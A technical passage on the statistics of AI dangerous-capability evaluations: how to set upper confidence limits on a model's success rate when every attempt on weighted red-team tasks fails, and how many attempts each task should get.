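The most favourable result for an inability argument is a test in which every attempt failed. The score is then zero under any weights, and so is every estimate of its variance. An interval built from a standard error would therefore run from 0 to 0, even though a model with a small chance of success can easily fail every attempt. The upper limit has to be calculated from the probability of failing every time.

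If N independent attempts all have success rate p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5 per cent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3 / N

The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the negative natural logarithm of 0.05. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, applies the formula to failures instead of successes. After 20 trials without a failure, a robot's true failure rate could be as high as 13.9 per cent, and after 50 it could be as high as 5.8 per cent. For the 64 attempts in the log, the limit is 4.6 per cent, just under the example's threshold of 5 per cent.

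This figure ignores the task weights and the repeated attempts within tasks. If tasks 9 and 10 are the critical ones, with two attempts each and 60 per cent of the score between them, the same 64 failures are consistent with a true score of about 32 per cent.

### Replacing N with the effective sample size

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they estimate how common a rare condition is from a clustered, weighted sample. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, modified the exact binomial interval and applied it to HIV and cocaine use in US health surveys. They replaced the number of observations with the effective sample size, E, and the number of positives with the weighted proportion times E. With no positives, that number stays at zero, and the upper limit becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/E).

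For the threat weights on tasks 9 and 10, Kish's weighting effect reduces the 64 attempts to an effective 10.8, which gives an upper limit of 24 per cent. The combined design effect at a ρ of 0.3 reduces them to an effective 8.0 and raises the limit to 31 per cent.

Both figures are approximations, because a design effect is a ratio of variances and the variance of a score does not determine the probability that it is zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends reporting a model of the clustering instead. The simulations that support the method also provide little evidence about this case. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, tested eight kinds of interval with the effective sample size in place of N. When the data were clustered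 and the design effect came from a simple estimate, all eight contained the true value too rarely. But they excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, which includes all-fail records.

An all-fail record also gives no information about ρ. The usual estimate of the effective sample size divides p(1 − p) by the estimated variance, and here both are zero. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out the US agency's rule for this case. Staff use the actual number of observations, and a reviewer decides whether to publish the estimate. Using the actual number does little harm in a household survey where ρ is a few hundredths, but in the ten-task log it would give an upper bound of 4.6 per cent under every set of weights.

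Evaluators therefore have to estimate ρ from other results, such as the same model's results on easier tasks of the same kind or a stronger model's results on the same tasks. Neither source shows what ρ is for a model that almost never succeeds, so evaluators should report the upper bound for several values of ρ.

### The exact limit for a fixed set of tasks

If the claim concerns only the ten tasks, evaluators need neither ρ nor a design effect. Let p_i be the model's true success rate on task i. If the attempts are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of (1 − p_i)^n_i over the tasks. Any combination of rates that makes this product at least 5 per cent is still compatible with the record. The upper limit is the highest score among those combinations:

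upper limit = largest Σ W_i p_i for which the product of (1 − p_i)^n_i is at least 0.05

The true score can exceed the limit only if the true rates are not among the compatible combinations, and in that case the model had less than a 5 per cent chance of failing every attempt. The evaluators therefore make a false claim at most one time in twenty. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to set an upper bound on the chance that an agent completes a task with several steps.

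To find the highest score, treat the 5 per cent as a budget. Raising p_i by a small amount δ adds W_i δ to the score and lowers the probability of an all-fail record by a fraction n_i δ / (1 − p_i). The gain in score per unit of budget is therefore (W_i / n_i)(1 − p_i), the attempt weight times the failure rate. At the maximum, this gain has the same value, λ, on every task with a rate above zero, which gives

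p_i = 1 − λ / (W_i / n_i), or zero if the attempt weight is below λ

The evaluator adjusts λ until the probability of an all-fail record is 5 per cent. In the log, each attempt on the critical tasks, 9 and 10, has a weight of 0.15, while no attempt on the other tasks has a weight above 0.01. The upper bound therefore assigns nonzero success rates only to the critical tasks, which had four failed attempts between them. Solving (1 − p)^4 = 0.05 gives a success rate of 52.7 per cent on each, and multiplying by their combined weight of 0.6 gives a score of 31.6 per cent. A model with these success rates that never passed any other task would still fail all 64 attempts 5 per cent of the time.

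#### The largest-weight rule

For small success rates, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so the condition on the rates becomes Σ n_i p_i ≤ 3. The score is the sum of n_i p_i multiplied by the attempt weights, and it is highest when the task with the largest attempt weight uses the whole allowance:

upper limit ≈ 3 × largest W_i / n_i

The rule is always at least as high as the exact limit, because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p). For the log, it gives 45 per cent instead of 31.6 per cent, because the rule is accurate only for small success rates and 52.7 per cent is not small. With fifty times as many attempts on every task, the rule would give 0.90 per cent and the exact limit would be 0.89 per cent.

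Epidemiologists arrived at the same rule by a different route. To compare cancer rates between countries with younger and older populations, they weight the cases in each age group so that the group counts as much as it would in a standard population. Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, built an interval for such weighted sums. For the upper limit, they allow for the largest change that one more case could make, which is the largest weight. With no cases at all, their formula reduces to

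upper limit = −ln(tail probability) × largest weight

The multiplier is 3.00 for a one-sided 95 per cent limit, which has a tail probability of 0.05. Fay and Feuer put 2.5 per cent in each tail, which raises the multiplier to 3.69.

One of Fay and Feuer's examples closely resembles the log. It uses rates of Down's syndrome in Michigan between 1950 and 1964 among children who were at least the fifth in their family. There were 740 cases, but none among the 327 births to mothers under 20, and the age adjustment gave each of those births more than 500 times the weight of a birth to a mother over 40. The adjusted rate was 75.5 per 100,000. Two other methods gave an upper limit of about 84, while Fay and Feuer's gave 188. In simulations with a plausible rate for the youngest mothers, Fay and Feuer's limit never fell below the true value, while the other two did so in 16 and 20 per cent of samples,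 when the intended figure was 2.5 per cent.

Fay and Feuer concede that their interval looks overly conservative. Tiwari, Clegg and Zou, in *Efficient interval estimation for age-adjusted cancer rates*, later proposed a modified version that was more efficient in simulations. When every attempt failed, however, an evaluator can reduce the limit only a little. If success rates are small, a model that can succeed only on the task with the largest attempt weight can have a true weighted success rate very close to the largest-weight limit and still fail every attempt 5 per cent of the time.

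### The limits compared on the log

The table assumes that all 64 attempts failed. Without any adjustment, the limit would be 4.6 per cent in every row.

| Score | Kish effect only | Exact, fixed tasks | Both design effects, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 4.6% | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Task-averaged | 6.4% | 10.5% | 12.7% |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 10 attempts each | 6.7% | 8.3% | 20.4% |
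| Threat weights, critical tasks have 5 attempts each | 11.4% | 15.5% | 23.3% |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 2 attempts each | 24.3% | 31.6% | 31.3% |

Kish's effect alone gives an upper limit that is too low, except for the pooled rate. In the last row, a model that passes 41 per cent of attempts on the critical tasks and none on the others has a true score just above 24 per cent. It would fail all 64 attempts 12.1 per cent of the time, so an upper limit of 24 per cent would be wrong for such a model 2.4 times as often as intended.

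Kish's formula effectively assumes that all ten tasks have the same success rate. If they did, the score would equal that rate regardless of the weights, and 64 failures would put its upper bound at 4.6 per cent. The 24 per cent bound is therefore too high if the tasks are equally hard, and too low if the model may be much better at the critical ones.

The limits of 31.6 and 31.3 per cent in the last row are close only by coincidence, because the example uses a ρ near 0.32. The exact limit covers only the ten tasks and does not depend on ρ. The limit with both design effects is meant for a wider class of tasks, and it would be 27 per cent at a ρ of 0.1 and 40 per cent at 0.744. If the critical tasks had ten attempts each, the two limits would be 8.3 and 20.4 per cent.

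#### Changing the weights or stopping early

The set of compatible rates used to construct the exact limit doesn't depend on the task weights, so it gives valid limits for every weighting at once. If five experts propose five sets of weights, evaluators can report all five limits, and the risk that any of them is too low is still at most 5 per cent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this property to cover many attempt budgets with one record. The limits also remain valid if evaluators change the weights after seeing the results, though they could still choose the most flattering definition of the score.

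Early stopping does not bias the limit the way it biases a success rate. As long as every attempt fails, the decision to stop cannot depend on differences between results, and the probability of the record depends only on the attempts that the evaluators ran. If they gave up on tasks 9 and 10 after two failures each, the limit would still be 31.6 per cent. This no longer holds if they would also have claimed inability after one or two successes, because each additional outcome that leads to the claim adds to the risk of a false one. Lost runs need the worst-case limits for missing attempts, since a run that crashed might otherwise have succeeded.

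### The beta-binomial model for a wider class of tasks

If the ten tasks are a random sample from a wider class, the model's success rate p varies from task to task, and the upper bound applies to its mean, s. The probability that n attempts on a random task all fail is the average of (1 − p)^n over the class. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*, a paper on drawing many answers to one question, that this average is never below (1 − s)^n. For example, suppose s is 5 per cent. If every task has that rate, ten attempts on one task all fail 60 per cent of the time. If the model instead passes half its attempts on one task in ten and never passes the rest, ten attempts on a randomly chosen task all fail 90 per cent of the time.

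The beta-binomial model assumes that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its two parameters determine s and ρ. After j failures on a task, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

s(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + jρ)

With s at 10 per cent and ρ at 0.3, the chance of success is 10 per cent on the first attempt, 7 per cent after one failure and 2.1 per cent after nine. To find the upper limit, the evaluator multiplies the failure probabilities of all 64 attempts and solves for the s that makes the product 5 per cent.

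The upper bound is 8.8 per cent at a ρ of 0.3, while using the effective sample size of the pooled rate gives 13.4 per cent. Both methods allow for clustering, but they differ in how much it weakens the evidence from a record of only failures.

The task weights do not appear in this calculation. If all ten tasks come from one population, every failure is evidence about the same s, and any weights that add to 1 give the same expected score. But threat weights make sense only if the model may be better or worse at the critical tasks. An alternative calculation treats critical and light tasks as samples from separate populations, each with its own mean, and finds the highest weighted score consistent with the observed failures. The table gives both versions when tasks 9 and 10 are critical, and includes a ρ of 0.48, the value from the *ClawsBench* pilot.

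| Assumed ρ | All tasks from one population | Critical tasks from their own population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 31.6% |
| 0.1 | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 36.6% |
| 0.48 | 11.7% | 39.6% |
| 0.744 | 17.4% | 43.5% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 46.6% |

If there is one population, the upper limit rises from 6.0 per cent at a ρ of 0.1 to 17.4 per cent at a ρ of 0.744, so evaluators should report it across that range. With separate populations, the choice of ρ matters less, because each critical task has only two attempts and so there is little repetition to discount.

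The limit also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the model instead has no chance on most tasks and one fixed success rate on the rest, the limit for one population at the same ρ of 0.3 is 11.0 per cent instead of 8.8. The gap widens with more attempts. Bay and Yearick show that under a beta distribution the probability of an all-fail record keeps falling towards zero, so the limit keeps falling too. With 100 failures on each of ten tasks, the limit would be 3.2 per cent under the beta assumption and 9.5 per cent under the two-type assumption. An all-fail record is not enough to determine which shape is right, so a developer whose limit is under the threshold only because of the beta assumption has a weak case.

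Evaluators can avoid assuming a value of ρ or a distribution shape by counting each task once. The probability of failing every attempt on a random task is at most the probability of failing the first one, 1 − s. If every attempt on K tasks failed, the 95 per cent upper limit on s is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/K), the same as when ρ is 1. This limit is 25.9 per cent for ten tasks and falls below 5 per cent at 59 tasks.

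### Which limit supports which claim

The same 64 failures give upper bounds from 4.6 to 46.6 per cent, depending on what the developer wants to claim. Tasks 9 and 10 are again the critical ones.

| Claim about the model's true success rate | Upper limit | Assumptions, besides independent attempts on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Average over these ten tasks, weighted by attempts | 4.6% | None |
| Average over these ten tasks, weighted equally | 10.5% | None |
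| Threat-weighted average over these ten tasks | 31.6% | None |
| Average over the wider class | 8.8% to 17.4% | One population, beta distribution, ρ from 0.3 to 0.744 |
| Average over the wider class | 25.9% | One population |
| Threat-weighted average over the wider class | 36.6% to 43.5% | Two populations, beta distributions, ρ from 0.3 to 0.744 |
| Threat-weighted average over the wider class | 46.6% | Two populations |

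Only the attempt-weighted average is below 5 per cent, and its weights depend on how many attempts the evaluators gave each task. A developer who reports "a success rate below 5 per cent" without saying which average it is relies on the attempt-weighted one.

At a ρ of 0.3, the limit for the wider class (8.8 per cent) is lower than the limit for the ten tasks weighted equally (10.5 per cent), although a claim about the wider class sounds harder to support. The beta-binomial model assumes that the tasks resemble one another, so ten failures on task 1 count as evidence about task 9. The exact limit does not rely on this assumption, so task 9 can be as easy as its own two failures allow. The exact limit is easier to defend for hand-picked tasks because they are not a random sample.

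None of these limits covers an attacker who can keep trying. A model with a 4.6 per cent chance on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 90 per cent of the time. The number of attempts that a test with no successes can cover also depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. They calculated how many tries at individual steps an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence. The result was 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than from the test's prepared starting points, and the test did not check this.

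To infer a missing capability from a low success rate, evaluators need evidence that a capable model would have passed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a positive control, a run of the same test on a model known to have the capability, and notes that almost no laboratory reports the result. If the control passes half its attempts on the critical tasks, a model with the same ability would fail all four attempts only 6 per cent of the time, so the failures are informative. If poor tools or short time limits hold the control to 10 per cent, a model with the same ability would fail all four 66 per cent of the time, so the failures are weak evidence that the tested model lacks the capability.

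## Choosing how many attempts each task gets

With two attempts on each critical task, 64 failures put the upper limit on the threat-weighted score at 31.6 per cent. If the evaluators had made 20 attempts on each critical task and 3 on each of the others, the same number of failures would have put it at 4.7 per cent. The evaluators could have worked out this allocation before the test from the task weights alone.

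### Attempts in proportion to weight

For a fixed set of tasks, the variance of the score is Σ W_i² σ_i² / n_i, where σ_i² = p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance of one attempt on task i. For a claim about a wider class of tasks, the variance also includes a term for variation between tasks. Attempt counts don't affect that term, so the same allocation suits both kinds of claim.

One more attempt on task i lowers the variance by

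W_i² σ_i² / [n_i (n_i + 1)]

Each further attempt on a task therefore helps less than the one before. An evaluator can start with one attempt per task and keep giving the next one to the task with the largest reduction. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, prove that this procedure gives the lowest possible variance at every budget. Apart from rounding, it makes W_i σ_i / n_i equal across tasks, so

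n_i proportional to W_i σ_i

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for surveys that sample several groups. If every task has the same variance, σ_i drops out and the attempts are proportional to the weights. Every attempt then has the same weight, 1 / N, so Kish's weighting effect is 1 and the pooled rate equals the threat-weighted score.

With the threat weights and 64 attempts, the exact shares are 19.2 attempts for each critical task and 3.2 for each light one. The one-at-a-time procedure gives 20 and 3, with a weighting effect of 1.003. The table compares this plan with the log and with an even split of 6.4 attempts per task (six or seven in practice).

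| Allocation | Attempts on each critical task | Effective sample size, fixed tasks with equal rates | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.3 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.744 | Upper limit for the ten tasks if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log | 2 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 31.6% |
| Even split | 6.4 | 32.0 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 12.5% |
| Proportional to weight | 20 | 63.8 | 14.1 | 6.5 | 4.7% |

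If the claim covers only the ten tasks, the proportional plan gives twice the effective sample size of the even split. If it covers a wider class of tasks, the difference is small, because under either plan the effective sample size cannot exceed 16.7 when ρ is 0.3, or 6.7 when ρ is 0.744.

The proportional plan also ties the test to one set of weights. For the task-averaged score, the same 64 failures would give a limit of 9.4 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent from an even split. If a second expert panel judged tasks 1 and 2 to be the critical ones, the limit would be 23.6 per cent. Evaluators who allocate by weight therefore need to settle the weights before they run any attempts.

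### When attempts differ in cost or variance

If one attempt on task i costs c_i, the useful quantity is the reduction in variance per unit of cost. Making it equal across tasks gives

n_i proportional to W_i σ_i / √c_i

Suppose an attempt on a critical task costs four times as much as one on a light task. The plan with 20 attempts on each critical task and 3 on each light one then costs as much as 184 light attempts. For the same money, the formula gives 17 and 6 attempts, which lowers the variance for the ten tasks by 11 per cent if they have equal success rates.

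However, the upper limit after only failures would rise from 4.7 to 5.1 per cent, just over the threshold in the example. That limit is at most three times the largest attempt weight, and the cheapest way to keep every attempt weight below a given value is to make them all equal. An evaluator who expects no successes should therefore keep each task's number of attempts proportional to its weight, whatever the attempts cost.

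Running the cheapest tasks first saves money but can lead to wrong verdicts. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed benchmarks to see when a partial run gives the same verdict on two agents as the full run. On tau-bench, a customer-service test, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5 per cent of the cost, but it never included enough tasks from every domain and produced several wrong verdicts. The replay covered only four systems, but a cyber test could easily have the same problem if its critical tasks are the expensive ones.

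Allocating attempts by expected variance can also leave some tasks with too few attempts for a safety argument. Suppose the evaluators expect the model to pass 10 per cent of attempts on the critical tasks and 1 per cent on the others. The best allocation of 64 attempts is then 26 on each critical task, 2 on each of four light tasks and 1 on each of the other four. If the evaluators are right, the standard error for the ten tasks falls only from 3.0 to 2.8 percentage points. If the model is weaker than expected and fails every attempt, the upper limit is 10.6 per cent instead of 4.7, because four tasks have only one attempt each.

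If the evaluators instead expect success rates of 2 per cent on the critical tasks and 50 per cent on the others, each critical task gets only 9 attempts. If all 18 attempts on the critical tasks fail, the model's average success rate on them could still be as high as 15.3 per cent. Under the proportional plan, 40 failures in 40 attempts would lower that upper limit to 7.2 per cent.

### Learning the variances from a pilot

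Evaluators rarely know the success rates in advance, so they estimate them from a pilot, a small first batch of attempts on every task. The simplest approach, plug-in allocation, treats the variances estimated from the pilot as the true ones, but these estimates are often poor when the pilot has few attempts. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) studies experiments that compare a treatment with a control and finds that plug-in allocation can be less precise than an equal split. This happens when the two groups have similar variances, so there is little to gain, or when extreme outcomes make the variances hard to estimate.

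Morikawa and colleagues tested plug-in rules on a simulated population of five groups with error rates from 2 to 35 per cent. Compared with an allocation based on the true variances, equal allocation had 1.4 to 1.5 times the mean squared error, and a plug-in rule that updated its estimates after every observation had 4.7 to 79 times. If a group showed no errors in the pilot, the rule treated that group's variance as zero and stopped sampling it.

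Their own method, TS-Neyman, draws a plausible variance for each group at random from the range that the data still allow, then gives the next observation to the group where it would reduce the error most. The draw for a group with little data is sometimes high, so the method keeps returning to that group. The error stayed within about 15 per cent of the best possible. However, each choice depends on the previous result, so a test would be very slow if its attempts lasted for hours. The results also affect how many attempts each group gets, which can bias the score in a small test.

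#### The Speculative Evaluation study

Shen and colleagues avoid the bias by dividing the test into two stages. The evaluators first run the same number of pilot attempts on every task. They then fit a hierarchical Bayesian model in which the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, estimating its mean and spread from all the pilot results together. The fitted model gives an expected variance for each task, which stays above zero even if every pilot attempt at the task failed. The evaluators divide the remaining attempts among the tasks by Neyman allocation, with at least one new attempt for each.

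The final score is a weighted average of the two stages:

score = w × (pilot score) + (1 − w) × (score from fresh attempts)

The evaluators fix w, the stage weight, before the test begins. The pilot score is unbiased because every task has the same planned number of attempts. The fresh score is unbiased whatever the pilot results, because they can affect only how many fresh attempts a task gets. Any mixture of the two scores with a fixed w is therefore unbiased. Adding up each task's successes over both stages would bring back the bias of early stopping.

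Shen and colleagues calculated the best pilot size and stage weight in advance from the number of tasks and the budget. For 100 tasks and an average of 8 attempts each, the pilot has 4 attempts per task and a weight of 0.48. With an average of 64 attempts each, the pilot has 16 attempts per task and a weight of 0.22.

They tested the method on six Qwen models and 18 groups of problems in mathematics, science and programming. To estimate the true success rates almost exactly, they collected 1,024 answers from each model to each problem, about 8.7 million in all. They dropped one of the 108 combinations of model and problem group because every success rate in it was 0 or 1. The table gives the variance of the score as a percentage of its variance under an equal split of attempts.

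| Average attempts per task | Plug-in allocation | Hierarchical Bayesian allocation | Allocation from the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3% | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 80.1% | 39.9% |
| 32 | 91.9% | 73.0% | 39.5% |
| 64 | 91.5% | 66.4% | 39.3% |

The hierarchical method cut the variance by 12.8 to 33.6 per cent on average. An evaluator who knew the true rates could have cut it by about 60 per cent, so most of the possible gain is out of reach when the budget is small. The plug-in method's figures are optimistic because Shen and colleagues chose its pilot sizes and stage weights after seeing which worked best. The hierarchical method was worse than an equal split for only one combination, by at most 2.4 per cent.

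These gains would probably be smaller in a test like the ten-task log, which averages 6.4 attempts per task, fewer than the smallest budget in the study. At 8 attempts per task, the method was as precise as an equal split of 9.4 attempts per task, but waiting for the pilot made the test longer. Even when the system started likely second-stage attempts early, the test took 11 per cent longer than an equal split of 8. An equal split with nearly the same precision as the method took only 4 per cent longer than the equal split of 8. The method saved time at 16 or more attempts per task. The study also covers single answers to equally weighted questions and assumes that attempts are independent. To apply the method to threat weights, an evaluator would multiply each task's expected variance by W_i² before allocating the second stage.

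### Minimum counts for tasks with only failures

Every rule that minimises variance takes attempts away from tasks on which the model seems never to succeed, because those tasks add little noise to the score. But an inability argument depends on those tasks. After repeated failures, the upper limit on the model's score falls only if evaluators keep running the tasks where a success they have not yet seen would count most.

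Suppose a pilot of three attempts on each of the ten tasks produces one pass, on task 1, and 34 attempts remain. Plug-in allocation assigns a variance of zero to the other nine tasks and gives each one more attempt. Task 1, which counts for 5 per cent of the score, gets the remaining 25 attempts. The two critical tasks get four attempts each in total, and if all eight fail, the model's average success rate on them could still be 31 per cent.

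A beta model with a mean success rate of 10 per cent and a ρ of 0.3 would do much better, giving each critical task about nine further attempts, or 12 in all. That is still well short of the 20 in the proportional plan. (Pilditch's optstop deals with the same conflict by tightening its stopping rules when the estimated success rate is near zero.)

Morikawa and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the variance of one average can leave too little budget for groups that matter for safety. They recommend a minimum count for every group. For an inability argument, the evaluators can calculate the minimum from the threshold. The upper limit is at most about three times the largest attempt weight, so it stays at or below a threshold T if every task has

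n_i ≥ 3 W_i / T

With T at 5 per cent, the minimum is 18 attempts on each critical task and 3 on each light one, or 60 in total. If all 60 fail, the exact limit is 4.9 per cent. Because the weights add to 1, the minimums always add up to 3 / T before rounding. An evaluator with 64 attempts at this threshold therefore has only four left to allocate by variance, and should use the proportional plan. With 100 attempts, 40 would be free for tasks where the model sometimes succeeds.

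These minimums assume that the model never succeeds. A single success would put the limit above 5 per cent, and a plan that allows for one needs about 93 attempts instead of 60. Evaluators have to choose between the two plans in advance, because adding attempts only after a success would raise the risk of a false claim.

Huang combines a minimum with Neyman allocation in a related problem, choosing which tasks to run when there isn't enough money for all of them. Each group of tasks first gets its proportional share of the task budget, rounded down but never below one task. The rest of the budget is divided in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the difference between the two agents' results. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, this method needed 50 per cent of the tasks to judge whether one agent beat another by more than 5 percentage points, compared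 with 55 per cent under the main method. But Huang took the standard deviations from completed runs, which an evaluator planning a new test would not have.

### More tasks or more attempts

No allocation of attempts can make up for having too few tasks if the claim concerns a wider class of tasks. Suppose the evaluators write two more critical tasks, so that four share the 60 per cent of the weight, and still run only 64 attempts, 10 on each critical task and 3 on each light one. At a ρ of 0.3, the effective sample size rises from 14.1 to 22.7. Doubling every attempt count on the original ten tasks would take 64 more attempts and raise it only to 15.3. For a claim about the tested tasks alone, doubling the attempts helps more. With no successes, it lowers the upper limit from 4.7 to 2.4 per cent, while the extra tasks leave the limit at 4.7 per cent.

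*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports the same pattern on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same number of calls but asked new questions before repeating any.

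New tasks cost money to write and check, however, and evaluators may have to build a whole target system for each one. Zhou and colleagues include this cost in the calculation. If a new task costs c_task, an attempt costs c_attempt and all tasks have equal weight, the best number of attempts per task is

n = √[ (1 − ρ) / ρ × c_task / c_attempt ]

If a task costs as much as 20 attempts, this gives about 7 attempts per task at a ρ of 0.3, and between 2 and 3 at 0.744. If a task costs as much as 100 attempts, it gives 15 and 6. Long agent runs are expensive, which lowers the ratio of task cost to attempt cost and favours writing more tasks. A rough estimate of this ratio is enough. On their programming problems, five runs per problem would be the best choice at a ratio of about 88. If the true ratio were ten times higher, five runs would give an interval 1.3 per cent wider than the best choice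 would. If it were ten times lower, the interval would be 9 per cent wider.

Some repetition is necessary even when it adds little precision, because ρ cannot be estimated from one attempt per task. Zhou and colleagues estimated it from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared the result with the other half. The estimates were off by about 0.1 on average, only slightly more than the 0.08 error with all five runs. Each half contained about 50 problems, so a pilot on ten tasks would give less accurate estimates.

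Repeats also matter when the claim covers only a fixed list of tasks and planned runs. Cheng and colleagues prove that one run per task can give exactly the right score without the evaluator being able to show it, since the evaluator can't tell from the data whether a second run would have agreed. They show that skipping a few randomly chosen tasks to free up runs for repeats can be worthwhile. With 880 tasks and a budget of 880 runs, their design would cover 851 tasks and repeat 29 of them. The design applies only to suites of at least 16 tasks, and it would not suit a threat-weighted test, which must not skip a critical task at random.

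### The record to publish

Readers can check the calculations in a capability report only if the evaluators publish the counts and choices behind them. Evaluators should break down the counts by task and by stage. The table breaks down the log's counts this way, using the earlier scenario in which 30 attempts crashed during setup and six were lost midway. An attempt counts as started once the model has taken its first action.

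| Tasks | Planned on each | Started on each | Completed on each | Scored on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5–8 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9–10 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Comparing started with completed attempts shows that tasks 9 and 10 each lost three runs that might have succeeded. The last two columns would differ if the evaluators had voided finished runs because of cheating or a faulty grader. Zhou and colleagues set a good example by reporting separate totals for the requests they planned, judged and analysed, and giving a reason for each reduction.

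The rest of the record fits on a page:

- The stopping rule, in enough detail for someone else to apply it, with the reason for every skipped attempt. If a pilot decided the later counts, the evaluators should add its size and the stage weight.
- The task weights, who set them, and the date, next to the date of the first scored attempt. If the weights changed later, the evaluators should publish both versions.
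- The value of ρ, the results it came from, and the other values tried. After a test with no successes, it has to come from other tests.
- The weighting effect and the clustering effect, separately. They are 5.95 and 1.35 for the log with tasks 9 and 10 as the critical ones, and 1.00 and 4.5 for the proportional plan. A large weighting effect means that the critical tasks need more attempts, and a large clustering effect means that the test needs more tasks.
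- The score and its upper limit under at least one other weighting. After 64 failures under the proportional plan, the limit is 4.7 per cent with the threat weights and 9.4 per cent with equal weights, so a reader who doubts the threat weights can see that the claim of a rate below 5 per cent depends on them.
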